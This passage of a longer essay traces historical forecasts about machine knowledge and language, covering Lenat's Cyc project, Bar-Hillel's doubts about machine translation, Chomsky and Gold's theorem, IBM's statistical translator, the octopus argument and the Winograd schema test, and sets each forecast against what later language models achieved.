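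Lenat and Feigenbaum also gave three estimates of the total, each about a million "frames", which are records that each describe one concept. One estimate multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames each to get 900,000. A Japanese dictionary project estimated one frame per word, for 200,000 words in each of a few languages. Marvin Minsky assumed that people store four lasting memories an hour from birth to adulthood, which comes to about 800,000 if that period is rounded to 200,000 hours. The agreement is less impressive than it looks because each estimate rests on a guessed rate, and none measured how much knowledge a program would need to read a newspaper.

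### The forecasts and what happened

Lenat and his collaborators repeatedly put numbers and dates on their expectations, so readers can check them. In their 1985 plan, they assumed that a worker could encode one encyclopedia paragraph a day. The encyclopedia had 30,000 articles, most of them one paragraph long, so encoding it would take about 150 person-years.

| Date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
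| 1985 | Encode a one-volume encyclopedia and most of the common sense behind it in about 150 person-years, within roughly a decade | By 1995, about 100 person-years had produced a million axioms, and Cyc was still not learning by reading |
| 1987 | Build the starting stock of knowledge in a decade, for 200 person-years and $50 million | The project used about 2,000 person-years and $200 million |
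| 1987 | After a second decade, spent learning from language, reach human-level breadth and depth of knowledge | In 2023 Lenat and Marcus wrote that Cyc's knowledge was often not broad or deep enough |
| 1995 | "Very high" hopes for machine reading and learning within ten years | Cyc's knowledge continued to come mainly from people |
| 2001 | With help from the public over the internet, reach 100 million assertions by 2007 | About 30 million assertions some two decades later |

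The totals for money, labour and size come from *Cyc*, Liu's obituary for the project. Liu found no evidence of general intelligence in the system. The project took ten times the labour and four times the money estimated in 1987. Each assertion cost a little under $7 on average.

A better test of Lenat's theory is whether the work sped up. If knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, the number of assertions added per person-year should have risen steeply once Cyc had its first million. Up to 1995, the team produced about 10,000 axioms per person-year. The later totals imply about 15,000 assertions per person-year for the rest of the project. The comparison is rough because the staff also built reasoning software and worked for customers, and the average could hide a late improvement. But an increase of about half is far less than the runaway growth projected in the 1987 graph.

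More money might not have helped. Lenat and Marcus write that Cycorp, the company that took over the project, tried larger teams and usually found that total output fell, partly because the work became less coherent.

Bar-Hillel's question about picking out the right facts also proved serious. Cyc's general reasoning procedure was so slow that more than a million consecutive queries timed out when they reached it, and Lenat's team eventually switched it off. They replaced it with more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, each fast on one type of problem, such as balancing a chemical equation. McCarthy had expected the move from the small example to practical problems to be easy, but for Cyc it took decades of engineering.

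In 2016, when Lenat considered Cyc largely done, a new company was selling it and the Cleveland Clinic was using it to help find patients for clinical studies, according to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which is sympathetic to the project's aims, calls Cyc's reception among researchers outside Cycorp "lukewarm" and suggests that its closed, proprietary nature may have been a reason.

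This record supports the second premise, which Lenat had denied. His team wrote far more statements than he had first thought necessary, and they were still not enough for the machine to take over the work of adding knowledge. The record doesn't prove that no team could have succeeded, since Cyc's slow reasoning and its isolation may have held it back as much as gaps in its knowledge did. But if the second premise was roughly right, the pessimistic conclusion depended entirely on the third.

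### How language models got around the third premise

Lenat had good reason to doubt that a machine could pick up common sense from text, because people seldom write it down. He pointed out, for example, that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter but half a table is not a table. No encyclopedia includes such statements, and a reader would find them confusing or insulting.

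But a text can depend on a fact without stating it. Hardly anyone writes that cats breathe, but people do write about cats gasping, cats with asthma and firefighters giving oxygen to a cat. Each of these sentences is more likely in a world where cats breathe. Cyc's staff relied on the same connection when they worked out unstated facts by examining what writers had taken for granted. They could do this with a single sentence because they already knew the facts. A machine without that knowledge needs a great many sentences, from which it can gradually learn the pattern.

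A model can learn that kettles heat water by predicting the next word, without anyone telling it so. Suppose it has read "When the kettle whistled, she filled her cup with the", and the next word is "hot". If it gives "hot" a probability of 0.05, its loss on that word is about 3.0. If training has linked whistling kettles to heat and it gives "hot" a probability of 0.6, the loss is about 0.5. Training strengthens whatever combination of weights makes the correct word more probable, and a combination that reflects how kettles work will also help the model predict words in many other sentences.

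This also means that a program can learn from a sentence before it understands it, which Lenat assumed was impossible. A language model only has to make a guess, and the text supplies the right answer however bad the guess was. Partial knowledge also improves the model's predictions. A model that has learned only which words are common predicts better than one with random weights, a model that has learned some grammar does better still, and facts about the subject help further. In the parity task, by contrast, getting nine positions out of ten right scored no better than getting none right, which made the task hard for gradient descent.

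Lenat's remark that learning happens at the fringe of existing knowledge may therefore also be true of language models. But a model's knowledge can start with the frequencies of words and grow from there through training, so the remark does not imply that people have to supply the first million pieces.

Nobody could have demonstrated this in 1984. The method needs vast amounts of digital text and computers far more powerful than those of the time, and Lenat's own experiments had suggested the opposite. But the third premise ruled out learning as a way to acquire the starting stock of knowledge, not just on the computers of 1984, and it was wrong about that.

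### Whether it is the same knowledge

In a paper that appeared a month before his death in 2023, Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that language models produce plausible text without the knowledge and reasoning that people use. They reported that ChatGPT said Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, and then said there was no way to know whether Romeo dies during the play. It also gave a wrong answer when they asked whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe. In an obituary of Lenat, Marcus wrote that such models have only an "illusion of common sense", because they may answer a question correctly in one wording and incorrectly in another.

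These examples are evidence of a real difference between the system and a person. Someone who knows that Romeo kills himself also knows that he dies, so a system that separates the two has not stored the fact the way a person does. Cyc would have derived his death from his suicide and shown the steps. Lenat and Marcus wanted a system that people could trust in fields such as medicine, where it matters whether anyone can trace an answer back to its sources.

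The defence changes the standard, though. In 1995 Lenat's examples of what machines could not do without hand-written axioms were choosing what "they" refers to, finding the right sense of "pen" and translating "water". A program that does these things reliably has met that standard, whatever form its knowledge takes. If the standard is instead to explain every answer and never contradict oneself, the failures of 2023 count against language models, but they do not make Lenat's forecast about the original standard correct.

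Marcus also wrote that if developers fix one mistake, similar ones will inevitably appear. That may be true, but it makes the claim hard to test unless someone says beforehand how rare the mistakes would have to become to count against it. The examples come from chatbots that much stronger models have since replaced. Systematic tests of common sense are better evidence than individual errors.

Lenat and Marcus conceded that much of what language models produce is true because patterns of language reflect the real world, although they called the reflection a "cloudy mirror". They also judged that Cyc was not as good as ChatGPT at understanding and producing language, and that it often knew too little. Chatbots could talk about almost anything, at least for a few exchanges.

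Their proposals for combining the two kinds of system reversed part of the original plan. Language models would translate English into Cyc's logical language, so a learned system would help fill the hand-written one. When they tried this with GPT-3, an early large language model, the output at first amazed Cyc's staff, but on inspection it had serious errors. In translating a sentence about someone touching a blue object on a certain date, GPT-3 made the date the thing that touched the object. They still thought that correcting such output might take less work than having Cyc translate the English on its own. In the other direction, Cyc would generate millions of common-sense statements for language models to train on, which would be of little use unless the models could learn common sense from text.

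### Prior knowledge and the speed of learning

Lenat's first premise still holds. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) agrees with him that anything worth calling AI must have a great deal of knowledge of the world built in, and treats how to encode it as a separate question. Language models are consistent with this premise. They do well on broad tasks because training has given them broad knowledge.

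The claim that knowledge speeds up learning also still holds. Lenat and Marcus write that a robot of 2023 might need an enormous number of spills and accidents to learn to clean a hotel room, while a person needs only modest experience because they already know so much. One reason is that prior knowledge leaves fewer possible rules to choose among. The formula for the number of examples gave 500 for choosing among 3.5 billion and-rules over 20 features. If a learner already knew enough to rule out all but 1,000 of them, the formula would give 20 × (6.91 + 3.00), or about 200. The experiment with hidden positions in strings of 100 bits also supports the claim. GPT-5-Thinking, which had already learned about programs and mathematics, needed only a tiny fraction of the number of examples with which the small model, trained from scratch, had failed.

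It doesn't matter in either case whether a person typed in the earlier knowledge or a machine learned it. Lenat had predicted a long, slow phase of accumulating general knowledge, followed by a phase in which a machine could learn new things quickly from a few examples or a plain explanation. That is a fairly good description of how language models developed, except that they acquired their general knowledge by training on text, while Lenat had expected people to enter it.

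## Predictions about language and translation

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel used the box and the pen to argue that machines would not translate well, thirty-five years before Lenat used them to argue for writing common sense into a machine. Bar-Hillel, the logician who had mocked McCarthy's advice taker, organised the first conference on machine translation, at MIT in 1952, when he was probably the only person in the world working on it more than half-time. He estimated that by the end of 1958 the equivalent of 200 to 250 people were working on it full-time, at a cost of about three million dollars a year. Most of them were compiling dictionaries and grammatical rules.

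### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel's best-known paper on the subject, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), gives the example of a boy who looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." A translator has to decide whether "pen" means a writing tool or a playpen, since other languages are unlikely to have one word for both. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to decide correctly. Readers decide at once because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are, but no dictionary or program contained such facts.

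The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949 that a machine could determine a word's meaning from enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for an intelligent reader, who already knows things the text leaves out. When colleagues proposed giving the machine that knowledge, he answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". People know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, and so on. A machine would have to infer such facts when it needed them, and nobody had seriously proposed how it could.

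Bar-Hillel also warned that the work already done was a poor guide to the work remaining. Suppose a program settles the meaning of 16 words in a 20-word Russian sentence and leaves three possible English renderings for each of the other four. The sentence then has 3^4, or 81, possible translations, down from tens of thousands, so the job looks nearly finished. He expected the last fifth of the work to take many times the effort of the first four fifths, and a few per cent to be impossible.

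This reasoning was a good judgement of the labour of writing knowledge down. Many of the rule-writers around him made the opposite mistake. Bar-Hillel's longer survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), described a group at Georgetown University that claimed fully automatic, high-quality translation from Russian was close. Erwin Reifler, who led the work in Seattle, believed the remaining linguistic problems would soon be solved for several important languages. Bar-Hillel offered to find printed Russian sentences that any such program would turn into gibberish or, worse, into fluent English with the wrong meaning. He recommended having a person correct the machine's output instead, which was sound advice for decades.

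Bar-Hillel was wrong, however, that high-quality automatic translation was unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". Language models easily handle his toy box example. They use the surrounding words, as Weaver proposed, but Bar-Hillel was right that those words are not enough. The models also need knowledge about sizes, which they learn from their training text. Bar-Hillel did not consider that source in his argument about encyclopedias.

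### Bar-Hillel on machines that learn

Bar-Hillel at first treated the difficulty of writing a translation program as a reason to study machine learning, not as evidence that a machine could not learn what people could not write down. In the 1959 version of his paper *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation*, he listed machines that learn to translate among the basic problems worth studying. He went further in his 1960 survey, writing that machines unable to learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word", would never consistently produce high-quality translations, and that the MIT group would have to take up learning machines if it kept to its aim.

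Two years later, Bar-Hillel had looked at learning machines and was unimpressed. In an April 1962 newspaper article, *The Future of Machine Translation*, he called speculation about them premature at best. That July he gave a lecture headed "Why machines won't learn to translate well", published in *Four Lectures on Algebraic Linguistics and Machine Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1962). In it he made one of the earliest explicit predictions about learning language from data, and he gave three reasons.

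His first reason was the poor state of existing learning machines. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, for example, started with the complete rules and a good set of strategies, and training only changed how it ranked the strategies. Bar-Hillel thought it would be "disastrous to extrapolate" from this to translation. Second, he doubted some researchers' hope that a computer could work out the rules of grammar from large texts by induction. He called "induction" a magic word, because every attempt to turn it into a precise procedure had failed.

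For his third reason, Bar-Hillel pointed to children, who almost completely master the grammar of their language by the age of four or five, after hearing and speaking what he estimated to be no more than a few hundred thousand utterances. He attributed this to an innate faculty for language that had taken hundreds of millions of years to evolve. He said engineers should forget about teaching a computer to construct grammars until they could give it a starting state like that of a newborn infant.

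In the lecture, Bar-Hillel also complained about rule-writing. Each improvement in a grammar of the usual type multiplied the number of rules, and one of the best programs had recently taken twelve minutes of computer time to analyse a 35-word sentence and still offered several analyses. But he used these facts against written grammars, and he gave separate reasons for doubting that machines could learn. The charge that symbolic researchers confused the difficulty of writing rules with the difficulty of learning therefore does not fit him, though his example is the one people most often retell.

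In the lecture, he limited his forecast to learning machines "as we know them today or foresee them according to known principles", and with that limit it held for a long time. The newspaper article says, without that limit, that the quality of automatic translation "will never approach" that of qualified translators. He was wrong that a machine must start in a state like an infant's, since a language model starts with more or less random weights. That requirement is less clearly wrong for a machine that learns only from what a child hears. A child's 300,000 utterances come to three million words if they average ten words each, and Llama 3.1's training text was about five million times as long.

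### Colorless green ideas

Part of Bar-Hillel's pessimism about grammar came from the linguist Noam Chomsky. According to *On the Compatibility of Generative AI and Generative Linguistics* (2024), Chomsky's early work helped lead to the rule-based models of language used in translation. In *Syntactic Structures*, Chomsky (1957) compared "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with its reverse, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Both are nonsense, but English speakers recognise only the first as grammatical. They also read it with normal intonation and remember it more easily. Chomsky assumed that neither sentence, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English. He concluded that "in any statistical model for grammaticalness" both would count as equally remote from English, and that speakers' knowledge of grammar is therefore not a matter of probability.

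Pereira (2000) pointed out in *Formal grammar and information theory* that the argument rests on an unstated assumption that a statistical model gives a probability of zero to anything it has not seen. A model that only divides counts by totals does that, but it also predicts new text badly. The remedy, called smoothing, is to reserve some probability for unseen events. One smoothing method, developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, had been in print since 1953.

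Pereira tested the two sentences on a simple model of his own. It predicts each word from the one before it, but by way of 16 hidden classes:

*p*(next word | current word) = Σ *p*(next word | class) × *p*(class | current word),

where the sum runs over the 16 classes. Nobody tells the model what the classes are. Training on newspaper text sorts words that behave alike into the same classes, so the model can expect a noun like "ideas" after "green" without having seen the pair. The classes also save a great deal of data. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 100 million possible pairs, while the class model needs only about 320,000 numbers. It made Chomsky's grammatical sentence about 200,000 times as probable as the reversed one.

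Sprouse and colleagues (2018), whose views are closer to Chomsky's, concede that the argument "does not go through empirically" for these two strings, though they found a much smaller ratio, about 38, using three-word sequences. They still doubt that a theory of grammar can be based on the probability of word strings. Pereira's calculation does not settle that question, because being probable is different from being grammatical.

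Chomsky made a better argument in a footnote. In a sentence that begins "the man who" and ends "are here", the error is the mismatch between "man" and "are", and any number of words can come between them. A model that uses only a fixed number of preceding words will miss the mismatch once the gap is long enough. This limits Pereira's model and the translation systems that followed, but it does not apply in the same way to a network that can use thousands of earlier words at once. In the same footnote, Chomsky wrote that he would not call a richer relation between statistics and syntax "unthinkable", but that every suggestion he knew of had obvious flaws.

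His book is about what a grammar is and makes no forecast about computers. Its influence came from readers who took it as a reason not to try getting computers to learn language. Read as a judgement of how hard language is to learn, the argument about the two sentences ruled out a whole family of methods because the simplest one fails.

### What Gold's theorem proves

Ten years later, E. Mark Gold published a theorem in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967) that many people have taken as proof that nobody can learn a language from examples alone. Gold's learner receives an endless series of correct sentences and names a grammar after each one. It succeeds if it eventually names a correct grammar and keeps that grammar from then on. The sentences may come in any order, as long as every sentence of the language eventually appears. Gold proved that if the possible languages include every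 finite language and at least one infinite one, no learner can succeed on all of them.

To see the main idea, suppose the only word is "very". Language 1 has just the sentence "very", Language 2 adds "very very", Language 3 adds "very very very", and so on. One further language, the unlimited one, allows sentences of any length. An opponent repeats "very" until the learner guesses Language 1, which the learner must eventually do because Language 1 might be the answer. The opponent then mixes in "very very" until the learner guesses Language 2, and continues like this forever. Every sentence of the unlimited language eventually appears, so that language is the right answer, but the learner never settles on it.

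Gold's proof needs an opponent who can withhold sentences for as long as it likes, and ordinary text has no such opponent. If one in ten sentences spoken in the unlimited language had more than three words, the chance of hearing 100 independent sentences with none that long would be 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. A learner that never hears long sentences can therefore conclude with some confidence that the language does not have them. Gold's learner cannot conclude anything from missing sentences. It must also find a grammar that is exactly right, whereas Valiant's standard allows a small share of errors.

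In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, the computer scientist Peter Norvig writes that James Horning had shown by 1969 that a learner can acquire grammars whose rules have probabilities attached. Pereira notes that this early work did not say how many examples were needed, and that researchers interested in how children learn seem to have ignored it. Gold, who did not claim that language was unlearnable, suggested that the range of possible human languages might be narrower than his theorem assumed, that children might receive corrections nobody had noticed, or that the order of the sentences they hear might be restricted. His theorem is about learning, not the labour of writing rules, and the mistake was to apply it to learners and texts that it does not describe.

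### IBM's statistical translator

In the 1980s most machine translation researchers still wrote rules, but some had learned from how hard that was. In 1984 Makoto Nagao proposed that a program should translate by imitating stored examples. In *A critique of Statistical Machine Translation*, Way describes asking him years later whether he had expected this method to replace rules. Nagao said yes, because "we cannot write a complete grammar" and nobody could be sure which rule to change when something went wrong, whereas adding another example was simple.

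The decisive work came from outside the field. In 1987 Fred Jelinek's speech-recognition group at IBM began to apply its statistical method to French and English. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recalls that none of them spoke French when they started. They treated a French sentence *F* as if someone had thought of it in English and garbled it on the way out. The program's task was to find the English sentence *E* that makes

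*P*(*F* | *E*) × *P*(*E*)

as large as possible. The first factor measures how likely the French is as a translation of the English, and the program estimated it from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. The second measures how likely the sentence is as English. Given "la maison bleue", the first factor might rate "the house blue" as highly as "the blue house", and the second would then favour "the blue house".

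To estimate *P*(*E*), the group predicted each word from the two before it. Many three-word sequences never occur even in a large collection of text, the problem Chomsky had thought fatal. The group had already dealt with this in its speech work by taking a weighted average of three frequencies: how often the word follows the previous two, how often it follows the previous one, and how often it occurs at all. A sequence that has never occurred still gets some probability this way.

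In 1988 the group submitted its first results to COLING, the main conference in computational linguistics. One anonymous reviewer wrote that researchers had recognised by 1950 that the statistical approach was mistaken, and added, "The crude force of computers is not science." The reviewer relied on an old consensus and a view of what counts as science, and gave no argument about how hard translation is to learn. Jelinek calls the review a rejection, but the conference accepted the paper and published it in its proceedings as Brown, Cocke and colleagues (1988), *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation*. Pierre Isabelle, who heard Peter Brown present the work at another meeting that year, told Way that people shook their heads and grunted in disbelief.

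By 1993 the US defence research agency ARPA was testing the IBM system, Candide, against Systran, a commercial system that relied on hand-built dictionaries and rules. White and O'Connell (1994) report in *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program* that eleven native speakers of English rated translations of 22 French texts. On a scale from 0 to 1, Candide scored 0.580 for fluency and Systran 0.540. For adequacy, meaning how much of an expert translation's content came through, Candide scored 0.670 and Systran 0.743. Systran also scored higher, 0.813 to 0.729, on questions that tested whether readers could find the information. After a few years of work, Candide was close to an established product but not ahead of it overall.

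The builders of learned systems did not confidently predict success either. According to Language Industry Monitor's *IBM* (1992), when a rival asked IBM's Robert Mercer in 1992 how he would remove the system's remaining errors, he answered that he did not know whether machine translation would succeed. Jelinek's group had also been "sure" that adding grammar would improve on its crude word statistics.

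### Wilks and the limits of statistics

Many researchers in symbolic AI held that a program had to represent the meaning of a text to translate it. Terry Winograd, known for an early-1970s program that followed typed orders about toy blocks, had argued for this view with a sentence about councilmen in which a reader must understand the situation to know who "they" are. Yorick Wilks, a symbolic researcher who had spent two decades on programs that represent meaning, was the most careful sceptic of statistical translation at the time. In *Developments in MT Research in the US*, Wilks (1993) admitted that IBM had done better than sceptics expected, but asked whether purely statistical methods had a natural ceiling.

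He thought statistical methods alone had a limit. By his account, IBM had used them to translate about 40% of sentences acceptably, and then improved only by adding linguistic information such as tables of word forms. His main technical reason was that the statistics covered sequences of only three words. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows eight trillion such sequences, and each additional word multiplies that number by 20,000, so even four-word sequences were impractical. He wrote that everyone agreed languages contain connections over longer distances.

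Wilks's test case was "The soldiers fired at the women and I saw several fall." To translate this into a language with grammatical gender, the translator has to know that it was probably the women who fell. Wilks could not imagine a serious statistical method getting this right, summarising a text or answering questions. But he saw that his argument might fail with a large enough collection of text, in which any phenomenon would leave a statistical trace. He added that generating whole novels would be trivial for a program that could use chains of 75,000 words instead of three, but he considered this impractical.

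Wilks was right about systems built on short word sequences. They did level off, although they first came to dominate translation research, as Way describes. Researchers then turned to neural networks. Adjusting a network's weights on one sentence also changes its predictions for similar sentences, so it can use a longer context without an impossibly large table of counts for every sequence. Google began moving its translation service to neural networks in 2016, and language models can now take in more than 75,000 words at a time.

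Like Lenat, he mistook the limits of the learning programs he knew for limits on learning in general. Neither man argued that if people found something hard to write down, machines could not learn it.

### Hofstadter and Google Translate

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (2018) published *The Shallowness of Google Translate* in The Atlantic a little over a year after neural translation came into use. Hofstadter had translated literature himself, and his research group wrote programs by hand to model how people make analogies. He gave Google Translate a short passage about a couple who have two of everything, including "his car and her car". French possessives agree with the thing owned, not the owner, so the program wrote "sa voiture et sa voiture", which loses the point of the sentence. Hofstadter argued that the program understood nothing because it processed words without connecting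 them to ideas. He saw no reason in principle why machines could not one day translate jokes, novels and poems, but he thought they would first need ideas, emotions and experiences like those of people, which he believed was "extremely far away".

In 2023 he told an interviewer that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had thought that a network which passes signals in only one direction could not do anything resembling thought, and the performance of language models had astonished him. He feared that AI would soon surpass people. His change of mind was more about AI in general than about translation, but it removed the basis of his 2018 forecast, which had been his view of what understanding requires and not anything to do with hand-coding.

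### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) gave the best-known recent argument of this type in *Climbing towards NLU*. Bender is a linguist who has built tools for writing grammars by hand. In their story, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in the messages, though it has never seen the things they describe. It then cuts the cable and answers one islander in place of the other. It can manage small talk, but when the islander reports an angry bear and asks how to fight it off with some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

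The paper's claim about meaning needs different evidence from its predictions about behaviour. The paper claims that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which Bender and Koller define as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. If meaning requires a link to something outside language, no performance in conversation can show that a system trained only on text has it. Philosophers can dispute this definition, but building better models does not refute it.

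The behavioural predictions were easier to check. Bender and Koller gave the bear message to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and its replies were useless. It also failed to complete "Three plus five equals", a task they argued was beyond any pure language model. In 2020, the year their paper appeared, OpenAI reported that its next model, GPT-3, trained only to predict text, added two-digit numbers correctly every time when its prompt included a few worked examples. Today's chatbots do far harder arithmetic and give sensible advice about bears. GPT-3 was close to a clean test of learning from form alone, but these chatbots are not, because developers have also trained them on people's preferences and often on images.

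The octopus story is a poor guide to how language models behave because the octopus reads so little. It sees only messages between two islanders who have never met a bear and so do not write about bears. The text used to train a language model includes hunting manuals, park leaflets and news reports, written by people who knew what bears and sticks were. The octopus might well fail when asked about bears, but a model trained on that text would not necessarily.

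### Whether language models refute Chomsky

Language models have reopened the dispute about Chomsky. In *Modern Language Models Refute Chomsky's Approach to Language* (2023), the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi argued that these models learn grammar from text without any built-in grammatical principles. He considers them better theories of language than any that Chomsky's tradition has produced.

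Linguists replied that he was answering a different question. Jordan Kodner, Sarah Payne and Jeffrey Heinz, in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), pointed out that children need several orders of magnitude less language than the models, and that Chomsky had wanted to explain how children learn from so little. Roni Katzir (2023) objected that the models do not separate what is grammatical from what is merely likely. Chomsky said that the models could learn impossible languages as easily as possible ones, and so could not explain why human languages have the form they do.

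Researchers have tested two of these objections. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small models on English and on distorted versions of it. Some versions had shuffled words, and others had rules that depended on counting words. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently, though the difference was smaller for some distortions than for others. Chomsky's claim that the models make no distinction between possible and impossible languages was too strong.

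The annual BabyLM contest, which began in 2023, tests the objection about quantity. Entrants may train on no more than 100 million words, roughly what a child has encountered by the early teens, or on 10 million in a harder division. In the first year, the best entries scored higher on the contest's tests than models trained on trillions of words. However, they had gone over the same text many times, which children cannot do, and the 2025 rules allow only ten passes. Much of grammar can therefore be learned from the number of words a child encounters. It is still unknown whether a machine can reach a four-year-old's level of grammar from what a four-year-old has heard. Bar-Hillel's third reason has held up better than the other two.

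### Translation in 2026

Bar-Hillel wanted a machine to match the average qualified translator consistently. Machine translation between languages with plenty of text now meets that standard in many uses, but Jurafsky and Martin rate it as equal to a professional's work only sometimes. Bar-Hillel worried most that output would be so smooth that readers would not notice the mistakes, and that worry is more relevant now that systems are fluent.

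Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have little written text, and machine translation into and out of them is worse than for languages with more. The obstacle for these languages is still learning difficulty in the strict sense, because too few examples are available. An experiment with Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, bears on the choice between rules and examples. Garrett Tanzer and colleagues (2023) gave language models a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences, and asked them to translate. Google reported the next year that its Gemini 1.5 model, with all of this material in its prompt, translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material.

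Seth Aycock and colleagues (2025) separated a grammar book's explanations from its example sentences and found that almost all of the improvement in machine translation came from the examples. Before that, it had looked as if a machine had finally learned a language from written rules.

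## Predictions about commonsense and the Winograd schema test

People understand Bar-Hillel's box in the pen and Lenat's whistling kettle only because they know something about the world. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque, who worked on representing knowledge in logic, proposed testing machines on a collection of such cases. He wanted to measure commonsense knowledge, the kind writers usually leave out. He also wanted an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, because programs could do well on it by joking and dodging questions.

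### How a Winograd schema works

Levesque named his test after Terry Winograd, who published this sentence in 1972: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", "they" means the demonstrators. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences like these, in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to. Levesque's best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" means the trophy, but if "small" replaces "large", "it" means the suitcase.

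According to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), both sentences in a schema had to sound natural and be so easy that a reader would hardly notice the ambiguity. Two other conditions ruled out shortcuts. Levesque excluded "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", with "carcinogenic" as the alternative to "pregnant", because pills cannot be pregnant and a program could answer without reading the rest of the sentence. He also excluded a sentence about a racecar that zoomed by a school bus because it was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together in text. Replacing the racecar with a delivery truck solves that problem.

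The pairing also protects the test against shortcuts. The tester picks one sentence from each pair at random, so a program that always chooses the nearest noun will be right half the time on average. The same is true of a program that relies on any other clue that does not depend on the word that changes.

In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern described the schemas as "Google-proof", meaning no obvious statistical test on a large collection of text would solve them reliably. They thought it "wildly implausible" that statistics about "feared" and "advocated" could switch the answer from one group to the other. They believed a program would need knowledge of space, time, emotions and much else, and that writing this knowledge in a formal language was "the most likely path to success".

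### What a program would have to be told about the trophy

The trophy sentence takes a surprising amount of logic. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the schemas, published a formal analysis of it, and he and his co-authors single out the word "too" as especially complicated. A simple version needs at least these statements:

1. A trophy is a solid object, and a suitcase is a container with a space inside.
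2. An object fits in a container if there is some position in which all of the object is inside that space.
3. If an object does not fit in a container, it does not fit in a smaller container, and a larger object does not fit in the original one.
4. Something is too large for a purpose if the purpose fails but would succeed if the thing were smaller.

Suppose that "it" is the suitcase. By statement 4, the trophy would fit if the suitcase were smaller, but by statement 3, the trophy would not. This is a contradiction, so "it" must be the trophy. If the last word is "small", the same reasoning rules out the trophy.

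Each statement still needs repairs. "Larger" in statement 3 cannot just mean greater in volume, because a long, thin trophy may take up less space than a squat one and still not fit. Cloth folds, so it can go into a box too small for a plate of the same width. "Fit" can also mean to fit closely, as a shoe does, and in that sense a small trophy would not fit a big suitcase. Even once repaired, the statements would not help the program with the next schema, in which Bob pays for Charlie's college education and Charlie acts as though it never happened. To decide which of them is "hurt" and which is "ungrateful", the program needs rules about money, generosity and gratitude.

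One experiment separated reasoning from the work of supplying knowledge. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020) describes a logic program by Arpit Sharma that solved 240 of 285 schema sentences when a person translated each sentence into logic and supplied the relevant background facts. When software did the translating and searched the web for the facts, the same program solved 120. The program could reason well enough to solve most of the test, and much of the failure came from the difficulty of supplying it with knowledge.

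The organisers were also wrong to expect that they could easily write large numbers of schemas. Davis managed about three an hour, and many promising ideas failed. One was "Tom's books are full of mistakes. Some of them are quite [foolish/worthless]." He dropped it because people talk about foolish mistakes much more often than foolish books, so a program could guess the answer from word association. The standard collection stopped at 285 sentences, and most researchers report scores on the first 273.

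### From near chance to 90%

The only Winograd schema contest took place in 2016. Six programs attempted a preliminary round of 60 pronoun problems. The organisers had taken most of the problems from existing books because finding them was easier than writing schemas. The best program got 58% right. According to the organisers' page, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, they awarded no prizes and never held the second round. Most of the other entrants had written into their programs only the knowledge needed for the published examples, and those programs did no better than chance on new ones.

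Progress then came very quickly. The scores below are for the 273 sentences, on which guessing gives 50%. In one study, people scored 92% on about half of the collection.

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | The contest winner's neural network | 52.8% |
| 2018 | Hand-written rules with web searches | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Language models with no training on pronoun problems | 63.7% |
| Early 2019 | GPT-2, with no training on pronoun problems | 70.7% |
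| May 2019 | BERT, with further training on pronoun problems | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, with further training on pronoun problems | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, with no training on pronoun problems | 88.3% |

A language model can take the test without special training. The tester replaces the pronoun with each of the two nouns and compares the probabilities the model gives to the two resulting sentences. If the model gives "because the trophy is too large" a higher probability than "because the suitcase is too large", its answer is the trophy.

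BERT is a Google model that learned by filling in words hidden from ordinary text. Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student, and his colleagues trained it further on Wikipedia sentences in which a computer had hidden a repeated noun, and on a collection of pronoun problems that were easier than real Winograd schemas. The resulting model scored 72.5% on the Winograd schema test in May 2019.

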